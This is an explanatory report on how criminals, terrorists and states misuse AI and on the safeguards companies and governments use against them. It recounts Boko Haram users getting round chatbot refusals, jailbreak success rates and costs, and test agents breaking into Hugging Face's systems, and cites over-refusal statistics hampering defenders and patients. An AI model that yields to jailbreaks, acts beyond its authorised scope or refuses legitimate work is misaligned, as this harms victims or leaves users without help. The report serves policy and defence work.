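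Anthropic argues that an AI assistant differs from a library because it can separate reliable information from misleading information, answer questions as problems arise and supply know-how that is otherwise hard to find. The trial supports this only in part, since participants got further with AI but most didn't finish. Newer models should give better answers, and users can show them photographs of an experiment, but the models can't yet give users the manual skill or patience the work requires.

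The time it takes to get trial results favours precaution. Hong's trial ended in August 2025, but its results did not appear until February 2026. If developers waited for a laboratory trial to prove that a model was dangerous, an open-weight model of similar ability might be available by the time the results came out.

In a survey published in July 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The experts thought this would rise to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. That increase of 1.2 percentage points would mean at least 1,200 more expected deaths a year. Their estimate fell to 0.4% if DNA screening was also compulsory and models had stronger safeguards.

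These are opinions about events with almost no precedent. Most of the experts expected AI to reach that test score only after 2030, but it had already done so when they answered. They may have underestimated how fast AI would improve, or overestimated how much a test score matters. The laboratory trial suggests that the second mistake is at least as likely.

The Forecasting Research Institute later asked forecasters about the laboratory trial itself. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a repeat of the trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The increase is smaller than fivefold, perhaps because novices are only one source of risk, along with accidents, trained scientists and states. Repeating the trial with 2026 models and adding participants with some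 laboratory training would do more to settle the disagreement than another written test.

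## Do criminals, terrorists or states gain most?

Criminals have probably gained most from AI so far, because they can use it in huge numbers of scams and break-ins and lose little when one fails. Terrorists seem to have gained less, although Boko Haram, one of the world's deadliest groups, uses chatbots routinely. States can do more with AI than anyone else, but the strongest already employed people who could do most of the same work.

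### The same tool in different hands

Developers often test whether a model could help an attacker without specifying who the attacker is. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), written for a master's degree at Tsinghua University, argues that they should describe the attacker in advance, much as medical researchers publish their plan of analysis before a trial. It proposes six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and how long the attacker can wait. The attacker's aims and tolerance of failure also matter.

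| | Criminals | Terrorists | States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Money | Fear, publicity, political or religious change | Secrets, influence, military advantage |
| Money | Profits pay for more attacks | Usually scarce | Plentiful by comparison |
| Skill | Can hire specialists | Few specialists | Permanent trained staff |
| Patience | Days to months | Days to years | Years |
| Tolerance of failure | High, since there is always another victim | Low, since failure can kill or expose members | Low for sabotage, higher for spying |
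| Main gain from AI | More victims per worker | Advice they had no expert to give | Speed and scale |

There are plenty of exceptions. North Korea steals money as a gang would, and some cults want mass death for its own sake.

An attacker's tolerance for failure largely determines whether they can use an unreliable tool. If the attacker gains *G* from a success and loses *F* from a failure, the tool is worth using when its chance of success is above *F*/(*F* + *G*). If a scam message earns $100 when it works and costs ten cents when it doesn't, the fraudster breaks even at about one success in a thousand. A terrorist cell that loses as much from a failed attack as it gains from a successful one needs a tool that works at least half the time. A government that would lose four times as much from exposure as it would gain from success needs one that works at least 80% of the time.

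These numbers are invented, but they may help explain why fraudsters could profit from early, error-prone chatbots while more cautious attackers held back. By the same reasoning, that caution will probably fade as models become more reliable.

How much AI helps also depends on what the attacker lacks. Fluent translation lets a fraud gang work in new countries. A terrorist group's media office gains readers too, but social media companies will delete much of what it posts. An intelligence service that already employs translators saves some wages and time.

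### Boko Haram

The best evidence about terrorists comes from north-east Nigeria. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science and Policy held 57 face-to-face interviews there with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement with two rival factions. Juelich had worked on the group for almost a decade, according to MCAC's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), but said she still had to build a lot of trust before people would talk.

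HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that the interviewees described using AI before, during and after attacks. They asked chatbots for help identifying captured military equipment, fixing weapons, improving explosives and understanding what had gone wrong in a battle. One former fighter recalled sending 200 men into an attack and losing 60 of them. The fighter said AI helped the group learn that sending only 20 sometimes makes sense. Any competent army officer could have given the same advice, but the group may not have had access to one.

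Both factions set up special AI units, which ASIS International puts at between five and 20 people each. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots, so they passed questions up to a commander or the unit and got answers back. Operatives linked to the Islamic State supplied laptops and paid subscriptions. They also came to the camps between 2023 and 2025 to train selected commanders, and one session drew 30 to 50 people. The chatbots sometimes refused to help, but trained users found ways round many refusals or switched to another account.

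They could also choose among several companies' products. *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks* (Chow, 2026) notes that the findings led to calls for the United States and China to act together. If only one country's companies tightened their safeguards, such a group could use the other country's chatbots.

Before this study, researchers had mostly looked at what terrorists post online, which is a poor way to find anything but propaganda. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, described African groups' use of AI as emerging and unsophisticated, and gave video editing as an example. Juelich's interviewees described much more advanced use in roughly the same period.

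Members of rival factions independently described similar units and training, which makes it less likely that they invented their accounts. But 27 people are a small sample of a large movement, and former fighters may exaggerate, or credit AI with an improvement that came from experience. ADF Magazine reports that the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists who were last involved in 2024, so some of what they said about 2025 may be second-hand. Boko Haram is also unusually quick to adopt new methods, so other groups may be well behind it.

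The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities. According to HSToday, it also does not claim that AI enabled any attack that would otherwise have been impossible. In a bolder passage quoted by ASIS International, several improvements together "enabled complex operations", such as drone attacks on several sites at once. The two statements are compatible if the group could have got the same improvements from human advisers, whom the Islamic State has sent for years.

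Even a modest improvement could matter a great deal in this conflict, which has killed about 43,000 people, or roughly 2,500 a year, since the uprising began in 2009. If AI raised the number of deaths by 5%, about 125 more people would die each year, and nobody could distinguish those deaths from the others in the statistics.

### Other groups and lone attackers

Other groups' use of AI is less well documented and consists mostly of propaganda. The terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian collected several cases in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in July 2026. At least one al-Qaeda affiliate has run workshops on making images with AI and written a guide to radicalising people with chatbots. The Islamic State's branch in Afghanistan has reportedly trained its propagandists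 to use AI since 2023. After an attack in Bamiyan in May 2024, a video showed an AI-generated newsreader reporting it, so no real presenter risked being recognised.

Nobody has shown that such material recruits more people. Byman and Subrahmanian point out that most propaganda fails, and that groups often put people off with their own brutality. They worry more about private conversation, because recruiters have traditionally relied on friendship and personal contact. A chatbot can act as a patient mentor to a lonely person at any hour, and someone who wants to build an extremist one can start from many existing models. In May 2026 Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted 368,944 that generate text, though many are small or nearly identical, so the choice of capable ones is much smaller.

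People have also used AI to plan attacks. Indian investigators allege that the main suspect in a November 2025 bombing in Delhi, whom they link to al-Qaeda, used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about making explosive devices. In January 2025 an American soldier blew up a car outside a Las Vegas hotel after using ChatGPT to prepare. He died, and seven other people had minor injuries. Police can usually recover a suspect's chats, so they will find many more such cases as chatbots replace search engines. But evidence that a suspect used a chatbot does little to show whether it made them more capable of carrying out an attack.

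Two recent tests suggest that terrorists can easily get help from AI models. On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, reported that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok had all produced viable plans for terrorist attacks, according to *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026). A month earlier the British charity Tech Against Terrorism announced that three in five models had failed its safety test. *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (Express Tribune, 2026) puts the number tested at more than 130.

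These results count against the developers' claim in July that their safeguards were much better than in 2024. They are weaker evidence about how much danger AI adds, because the tests measured what the models would provide and nobody tried to carry out the plans. An attacker who drives a lorry into a crowd needs hardly any plan, and one with a viable plan for a bombing must still obtain the materials and build the bomb unnoticed.

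### Why terrorism may change only gradually

Byman and Subrahmanian expect AI to lower barriers for terrorists without transforming terrorism, mainly because they think terrorist groups are conservative. A new kind of bomb that fails to explode wastes scarce money, embarrasses the group and may lead the police to its members, whereas guns and familiar types of bomb work well enough. Those weapons accounted for more than 80% of attacks in the past decade. Terrorists adopt new technology, but usually after it has become cheap and common, as the Islamic State did with social media. Byman and Subrahmanian draw on a May 2026 article in CTC Sentinel, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, which makes much the same case.

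They also think that a lack of information seldom stops an attack. Untrained people panic, make mistakes or fail to get what they need, and a chatbot can't supply nerve or comrades who trust each other. They therefore expect "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors". Most groups also don't want to kill as many people as possible, because they need to keep their supporters and an epidemic would kill them too.

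Conservatism is a good explanation for why terrorists avoid untried weapons, but a much weaker one for why they would avoid advice about the weapons they already use. "Trial and error can kill you. AI gives you accuracy," a former fighter told Juelich, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). Someone who fears a bomb going off in his hands has good reason to consult a chatbot first. Byman and Subrahmanian published on 10 July, the same day as Juelich, so they couldn't take these interviews into account.

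Her findings don't refute them, though. They had predicted that AI would help with planning and gradually improve existing methods, which is mostly what the interviewees described. But they seem to have underestimated how organised the use of AI had already become. In December, Byman introduced Juelich's article in Lawfare by writing that terrorists were turning to AI "for far more than propaganda".

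The argument about motives also has exceptions. Byman and Subrahmanian worry about cults and about what the FBI calls nihilistic violent extremists, people who hate society and want it to collapse. Such people have no supporters to lose. Some of Juelich's interviewees also expressed openness to weapons that cause mass casualties, although their group's use of AI was conventional. Expressing openness in an interview is very different from attempting an attack, but it weakens the assurance that an ordinary insurgent group would never want such weapons.

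### How a first major attack might happen

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center on 15 October 2026, starts from the premise that a cyber, biological or chemical attack has already happened. It then works backwards to identify mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments that might have contributed. It includes two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions that future events could prove wrong. Juelich co-wrote it, so it isn't wholly independent of the Nigerian research.

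Stephen Casper, another co-author, told the Harvard Gazette that he defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, reports that Casper thinks the means and the kind of model involved are fairly predictable. The likely means is a cyber, biological or chemical attack, the dangers that companies and government institutes already test for. He expects the model to be either open-weight or closed with poor safeguards.

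People who warn about AI rarely make predictions that could fail, and it is welcome when they do. But Casper's expectation about models, as he put it in the interview, would be hard to disprove. Only an attack using a well-protected closed model would contradict it, and after such an attack most people would conclude that the model had been poorly protected. To test the prediction, someone needs to define poor protection beforehand.

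The word "enabled" causes a similar difficulty. The Nice lorry attack easily passes the threshold of 50 deaths, but few people would call it AI-enabled even if the driver had asked a chatbot about the route, because he could have used a map. Most would call a bombing AI-enabled if a chatbot had corrected a mistake that would have stopped the bomb from working. Many real cases will fall between these, and investigators will have to guess what the attacker could have done without AI.

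An opinion piece in Breaking Defense (2026) argues that terrorists are most likely to use AI for conventional attacks, and that AI companies should take these about as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The cases so far support this, since almost every terrorist known to have used AI for an attack used it for guns, bombs or drones. But an attack with an engineered virus could kill far more people than any conventional bomb, so a company could reasonably spend more on preventing one even if it is much less likely.

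The CSIS and Belfer studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Byman and Subrahmanian describe what AI will do to terrorism in a typical year, but accept that "small probabilities combined with catastrophic consequences justify sustained vigilance". The Belfer researchers study a single extreme event. In a Hudson Institute essay, the Islamic State specialists Broekaert and Clarke take a position between the two, arguing that AI makes the worst cases worse but the more likely ones only moderately so. How much a plot's success depends on the model remains in dispute. A badly protected model could help plots succeed if most now fail for lack of expertise, but if they fail for lack of nerve, materials or organisation, better safeguards would prevent fewer attacks than the Belfer study implies.

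### Do weaker states catch up?

Suppose a hypothetical weak state has 50 skilled hackers and a strong one has 5,000. AI's effect on the balance between them depends on how its benefits are distributed.

| What AI does | Weak state's capacity | Strong state's capacity | Strong state's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 5,000 | 100 times |
| Triples everyone's output | 150 | 15,000 | 100 times |
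| Adds the work of 1,000 people to each | 1,050 | 6,000 | 6 times |
| Adds work in proportion to spending (100 people against 50,000) | 150 | 55,000 | 367 times |

A weak state that downloads a good open-weight model is at first in something like the third situation, because it gets skills it couldn't train people for. As it tries to run more copies or build its own models, money and computer chips matter more, and it moves towards the last situation. OpenAI argues in a paper on international security that general-purpose technology and economic strength have often shifted the balance of power more than particular weapons have. For example, the marine chronometer, a clock that let sailors work out their longitude, was made for trade but transformed naval warfare. OpenAI benefits if governments see AI this way, but the history is sound and suggests that rich states will gain most in the long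 run.

North Korea shows what a poor state can do without catching up with richer ones. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025, and it built the hacking force behind such thefts long before it had chatbots. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that North Korean workers who couldn't write basic code were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies. AI helped those workers, but the state had already recruited them, supplied false identities and arranged to collect their wages.

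AI may most help weapons programmes in mid-level states, which have laboratories and patience but too few top specialists. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. This is weak evidence that the model could help them. But unlike the novices in the laboratory trials, a state can have trained staff check a model's answers and repeat a failed experiment for years.

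The evidence on computer attacks has changed quickly. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026), based on a meeting in July 2025, describes criminals and state-linked attackers as adopting AI incrementally, with established methods still dominant. Two months after that meeting, Anthropic detected the Chinese spying campaign in which Claude carried out most of the tasks.

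States can also pass capabilities on to armed groups. Byman and Subrahmanian think Iran might use AI to help its allies find weak targets and spread propaganda, but that fear of retaliation would limit this help. A sponsor also has reason to worry about what a well-equipped group might do next. Wars make such arrangements more likely. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) concludes that more conflict among lesser powers would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism, especially biological terrorism. It judges, with low confidence, that there is a realistic possibility that AI-enabled coordination would contribute to this.

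### What is a "rogue state"?

The University of Cambridge's 2018 announcement warned about "rogue states", a term with no definition in international law. American officials popularised it in the 1990s for countries such as Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea, which they accused of sponsoring terrorism and seeking weapons of mass destruction. In 2000 the State Department replaced it with "states of concern", partly because calling a government a rogue made negotiating with it awkward. The next administration soon revived the old term. In a book from the same period, the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that the United States itself met the description.

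The United States also keeps a legal list of state sponsors of terrorism. Countries on the list face set penalties but can get off it, as Libya did in 2006 after giving up its weapons programmes. But it is one government's list, and politics affects which countries are on it.

The label "rogue state" is misleading as well as partisan when applied to AI misuse, because it brings to mind poor and isolated countries. Chinese and Russian groups carried out much of the best-documented state misuse, yet few people call either country a rogue state, perhaps because both are permanent members of the UN Security Council. The 2026 warning's term, "hostile state", covers both, but which states count as hostile depends on who is speaking. It is clearer to describe the conduct. A government that secretly uses AI to break into a foreign ministry is misusing it, even if that government is an ally.

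### Does AI narrow the gap between small groups and states?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that AI lowers the barriers to large-scale attacks "that were previously limited to nation-states". This is partly true of work done entirely on a computer. The French-speaking activist's month-long hacking campaign would once have taken a team, though a team of criminals could have done it, not only a state.

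It is much less true of violence. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses Aum Shinrikyo as an example of a group that could have done far more harm with AI. Even with its scientists and money, the cult killed only 13 people when it released sarin on the crowded Tokyo subway in 1995, according to the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point. Better advice might have prevented some of its mistakes, but a cult today would still have to make and release its weapon while police used AI to look for the group.

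States gain more than small groups do from AI that analyses intelligence. Software can transcribe and translate intercepted phone calls, connect scattered financial records and follow vehicles in satellite images, but only for someone who already has the calls, records and images, and a terrorist cell has nothing comparable. Analysts quoted in Semafor's *Experts warn of new terrorism threats from AI, drones* (2026) think the global jihadist movement is now too fractured to mount another operation as sophisticated as the September 11 attacks, although they consider the threats from new technology equally dangerous.

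However, a small group can do serious harm without rivalling a state, because it only needs to get past the defences of one hospital, water company or crowded station. AI could make that easier even if it also leaves states further ahead of small groups than ever.

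## What can AI companies do to prevent misuse?

AI companies can make misuse slower and more difficult, but they can't prevent it entirely. By late 2025 AISI had found a way round the safeguards of every system it had tested. Companies therefore use several layers of protection, so that an attacker who gets past one may still fail at the next.

### Testing before release

Developers test a model before release to find out what it could help an attacker do, which determines how much protection it needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't release a model that reaches the High threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical threshold, the framework also requires safeguards during development, since a model that capable could do harm before its release.

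These tests delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI held back parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model on 3 September.

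Such a delay also keeps the model from honest users, including defenders. The tests can cause harm too. Agents running one of OpenAI's hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks afterwards.

A test can prove that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one. AI companies also decide for themselves how much protection is enough. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders.

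### Training a model to refuse

Training a model to refuse harmful requests works well when people ask openly, but less well when they use jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's own set of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Deciding when to refuse is hardest in dual-use fields, where the same knowledge serves good and bad purposes. Suppose someone asks how to find out which computers on a network are missing last month's security update. The best answer is the same for a network manager who wants to install the update and an intruder who wants to choose a target. The model can't verify whether the person asking has permission to be on the network.

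A developer therefore has to choose which mistake to make more often. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's public models block most cyber work. Many defenders have met high refusal rates across all the frontier models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Better training can reduce both mistakes, although it cannot enable a model to know who owns a network. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessor while refusing fewer harmless ones.

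### Filters on requests and answers

Filters, such as the classifiers that Anthropic introduced with Claude Opus 4, can catch a harmful answer when the model fails to refuse a request. Anthropic sets its filters to block somewhat more than the material it is worried about, and calls this extra coverage a "safety margin". A wider margin catches more disguised requests but also blocks more innocent ones.

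Claude Fable 5 had a wider margin than earlier models. When a biology question triggered a filter, the system switched to a less capable model. Those affected included people trying to understand their symptoms or lab results, and Anthropic's August 2026 update was meant to help them. Anthropic again chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking, though its filters made fewer mistakes than Fable 5's had at launch.

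The filters and other safeguards seem to make attacks much harder. SC Media reports that Anthropic's automated attacks succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5, compared with 56.6% against Claude Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successes on more realistic ones. The company also offered outsiders rewards for breaking the safeguards. In about 100,000 attempts, they found two jailbreaks that worked for particular tasks and none that worked generally. However, they spent an estimated 1,000 hours in total, an average of 36 seconds per attempt, so few attempts can have involved much thought.

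### Watching accounts

Monitoring accounts and banning suspicious users makes the other layers much stronger, because it limits how often an attacker can try.

Suppose each harmful request has an 8.5% chance of getting through. Someone who can keep trying has a better than 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 27 attempts. But if an attack needs ten answers and the company closes the account after three blocked requests, the chance of getting all ten before then is about one in a billion.

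This calculation assumes that each request succeeds or fails independently, which isn't true for somebody with a universal jailbreak, a method that works on a wide range of harmful requests. That person gets most of the ten answers and triggers few blocks, which is why testers look for universal jailbreaks in particular.

OpenAI now monitors high-risk users across conversations, and Astra refuses a broader range of requests from their accounts. The company warns that its checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks with no obvious connection to security. Monitoring also requires a company to store and examine what its customers write.

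In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the biosecurity specialist David Stiefel finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted every case in its September 2026 threat report. But a company can only report the cases it detected, so every case in the report would have been detected however many Anthropic missed. Some of the attackers stole large amounts of data before Anthropic stopped them, and a banned user can open another account or go to another company.

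### Identity checks and access for trusted defenders

If a question doesn't reveal who is asking, a company can check separately. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now relax their safeguards for security professionals who prove who they are. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it allows | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Investigating break-ins, analysing malicious software | No default limit | Two days |
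| Red Team | Organisations | Authorised test attacks | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | 25 | None |

Individuals need a passport or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations applying for the Red Team tier must confirm that they run background checks and supply evidence of their work, such as professional certificates or a past test report. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the highest tier. Anthropic bans extortion, mass destruction of data and some other activities in every tier, and generally requires members to let it keep their data.

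OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Blue removes the filters around the general-purpose model, and Red gives access to models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares how often the models complete advanced requests, such as developing an exploit:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public version | 1.5% |
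| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Even with the filters removed, the model still refused nearly all of these requests. Blue is meant for more ordinary defensive work. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes an earlier version of the programme, in which the public model would not demonstrate a published flaw, but the same model did so for a verified defender.

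An account with such access is worth stealing, so since September 2026 OpenAI has required individual Daybreak members to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device. A deeper weakness of identity checks is that they don't establish what somebody intends to do. An employee of a respectable firm can misuse their access, and North Korean workers already get jobs at American companies under false identities. The checks also favour established firms. A talented researcher working alone can't get beyond Anthropic's first tier.

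Companies also release new models in stages, giving defenders access first. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to let them search their own software for flaws. They had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by the time Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join.

Even trusted users now face tighter limits. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and fixing flaws, with stricter protections against misuse than before. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* that OpenAI trained the model to be more cautious about users' intentions.

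### How hard are the safeguards to break?

The best-protected models have become much harder to jailbreak. AISI searched two systems, released six months apart, for universal jailbreaks that would produce answers about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first system and more than seven hours to break the second, about 40 times as long. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

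Safeguards that take a skilled person seven hours to break still hold for less than a working day. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's team got hacking advice out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* describes a universal jailbreak, probably from the same test, that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks in the best-defended systems.

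Protection against misuse varies greatly between companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research non-profit FAR.AI, estimates the cost of finding a universal jailbreak with FAR.AI's tools. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The estimated cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5, or $24 for hacking alone, and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one would cost more than $14,000.

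These figures depend on FAR.AI's tools, and an expert might do better. Someone has found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, an article co-written by one of the researchers who did such tests. But the gap between the companies is too large for the method to explain. AISI also found that a model's general ability is a poor guide to how well protected it is, and that the developer's effort matters most.

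An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the job. Spending more on Claude's safeguards does little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok for $58. That spending matters more when the best-protected model can do something the others can't.

An attacker also has to pay for a jailbreak only once. With the safeguards switched off, AISI's simulated takeovers using GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168 each. If an attacker first had to spend $14,000 on a jailbreak, a single takeover would cost $14,168, but over 1,000 takeovers the jailbreak would add only $14 to each. Strong safeguards therefore deter an amateur with one target more than a gang with hundreds, unless the company quickly finds and blocks the jailbreak. OpenAI has a team on call day and night to do this.

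### Protecting the model from theft

Most of these layers are useless once a thief has copied the model's parameters, so Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its computers. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the copies of the model it saves during training and more strictly isolated the systems it uses to develop the model.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking in. In distillation, a developer collects many answers from one model and trains another on them. OpenAI's *Security* news page lists an announcement from 30 September 2026 that the company had disrupted a coordinated distillation campaign. AI companies sell their models' answers, so encryption doesn't prevent distillation. They have to detect unusual patterns of requests, as they do with other misuse. The new model may acquire the abilities without the safeguards, particularly if its developer publishes the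 weights.

### The dispute over open-weight models

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all the protections described so far. AISI found that basic techniques can easily remove even trained refusals. If testers discover a jailbreak in a closed model, the developer can fix it for everybody. With an open-weight model, attackers can keep the old version even after the developer publishes a better one.

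Releasing models openly helps people who defend networks, as well as outside researchers and small companies. A hospital can use an open model to search its network for flaws without sending sensitive records to another company. A security researcher doesn't have to wait two weeks for permission or try to get a harmless question past a filter.

People who rely on an open model also benefit because nobody can withdraw it. In June 2026 Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after their launch, to comply with a US order that blocked foreigners from using them. The government later allowed Mythos 5 back only for a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers, O'Brien (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. A company in Brazil that had built its defences around either model would have suddenly lost access to it, but could have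 kept using an open-weight model.

The danger a release adds depends on what people can already download. A model no better than existing free ones adds little, even without safeguards, but the first open model that can help a novice with a dangerous task adds a lot. It makes sense to judge each release separately and to test the model in the form an attacker would use. Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI retrained a copy to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this copy stayed below its High threshold.

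Companies can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge, but an attacker would have to teach a filtered model the missing subject, which requires having the material and knowing what matters in it. AISI has seen early evidence that filtering can keep a model from learning harmful skills while it retains useful ones, but it is still unclear how precise and effective the method can be.

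Filtering a model's training data probably suits biology better than hacking. A developer could leave out specialised papers on dangerous viruses and still produce a good general assistant, though virologists would find it less useful. Hacking draws on the same knowledge as ordinary programming, so removing that knowledge would ruin the model for most customers. A filtered model could still read a paper a user gave it, or find one on the web. That would help an expert who knows which paper to look for more than it would help a beginner.

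### Do safeguards buy enough time?

AISI doesn't expect safeguards to prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly and somebody will eventually build an unprotected one. It argues that strong safeguards on the leading models can still create an "adaptation buffer", a period when defenders know about a dangerous ability and most attackers can't yet use it. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* makes a similar argument about computer security and calls the period a "defender's window".

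The opposing view is that free, open-weight models will soon make the safeguards irrelevant. In 2026 these models were only about four to seven months behind the best models at hacking. That is enough time for a software company to find and fix many flaws, as the first Glasswing partners did in about two months, but not nearly enough to replace a hospital's old computers or make DNA screening compulsory.

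The end of the buffer also affects the two fields differently. In computer security, a company that has used the newest model to repair its software has less to fear from a model seven months older, and each new model renews the company's lead. But improvements in the best models don't make a biological virus harder to make. Once a free model gives a novice enough help to make one, safeguards on the closed models will do little to stop that novice.

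Many attackers still use closed models even though they could download open ones. Anthropic banned hundreds of accounts for malicious hacking in the year to March 2026, and the Islamic State paid for Boko Haram's chatbot subscriptions. Closed models are better and easier to use, and the largest open models need expensive hardware. Attackers who don't own that hardware have to rent it, so the hosting company may notice them. But nobody knows how many attackers have switched to open models.

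The gap could also grow. AISI notes that its size depends on the cost of the chips and data needed to train a leading model, and on whether the developers of the best open-weight models keep giving them away.

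## What can governments do about AI misuse?

Governments can act before or when a company releases a model, or after a crime. They can also protect likely victims. As of December 2026, the European Union and California impose binding duties on AI developers. Britain and the US federal government rely mostly on developers' cooperation, although in June American officials made one company withdraw its two newest models within a day.

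| Measure | Status in December 2026 | What it asks of developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding | Test the most capable models, reduce serious risks, report incidents |
| California's frontier-model law | Binding | Publish a safety plan, report critical incidents |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | Give the government early access |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Voluntary | Hire outside auditors, set internal standards |
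| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Voluntary | Let the institute test models |

### Before release

The EU's duties are the broadest. They took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must test these models, including by trying to break their safeguards, and must reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply, and developers who follow it must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Fraud is the main part of the 2026 warning that is missing from the list.

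California's law, in force since January 2026, covers AI models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure, and its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, which is also Stephen Casper's threshold for a major AI-enabled attack. The law doesn't require outside testing. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, whereas the EU can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $600 million for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

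California may have to defend its law in court. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* describes a federal process for identifying state AI laws to challenge and a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge them.

Britain has no comparable law. In 2024 the government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but AISI still can't compel a company to hand over a model. Companies often cooperate anyway. Anthropic, for example, let AISI test the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 in the weeks before its launch. But a developer with something to hide can refuse, and because AISI depends on goodwill, it has a reason not to embarrass the companies that cooperate.

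The American system is also voluntary on paper. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, tells the National Security Agency to use a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. The test covers only hacking ability, so a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the order.

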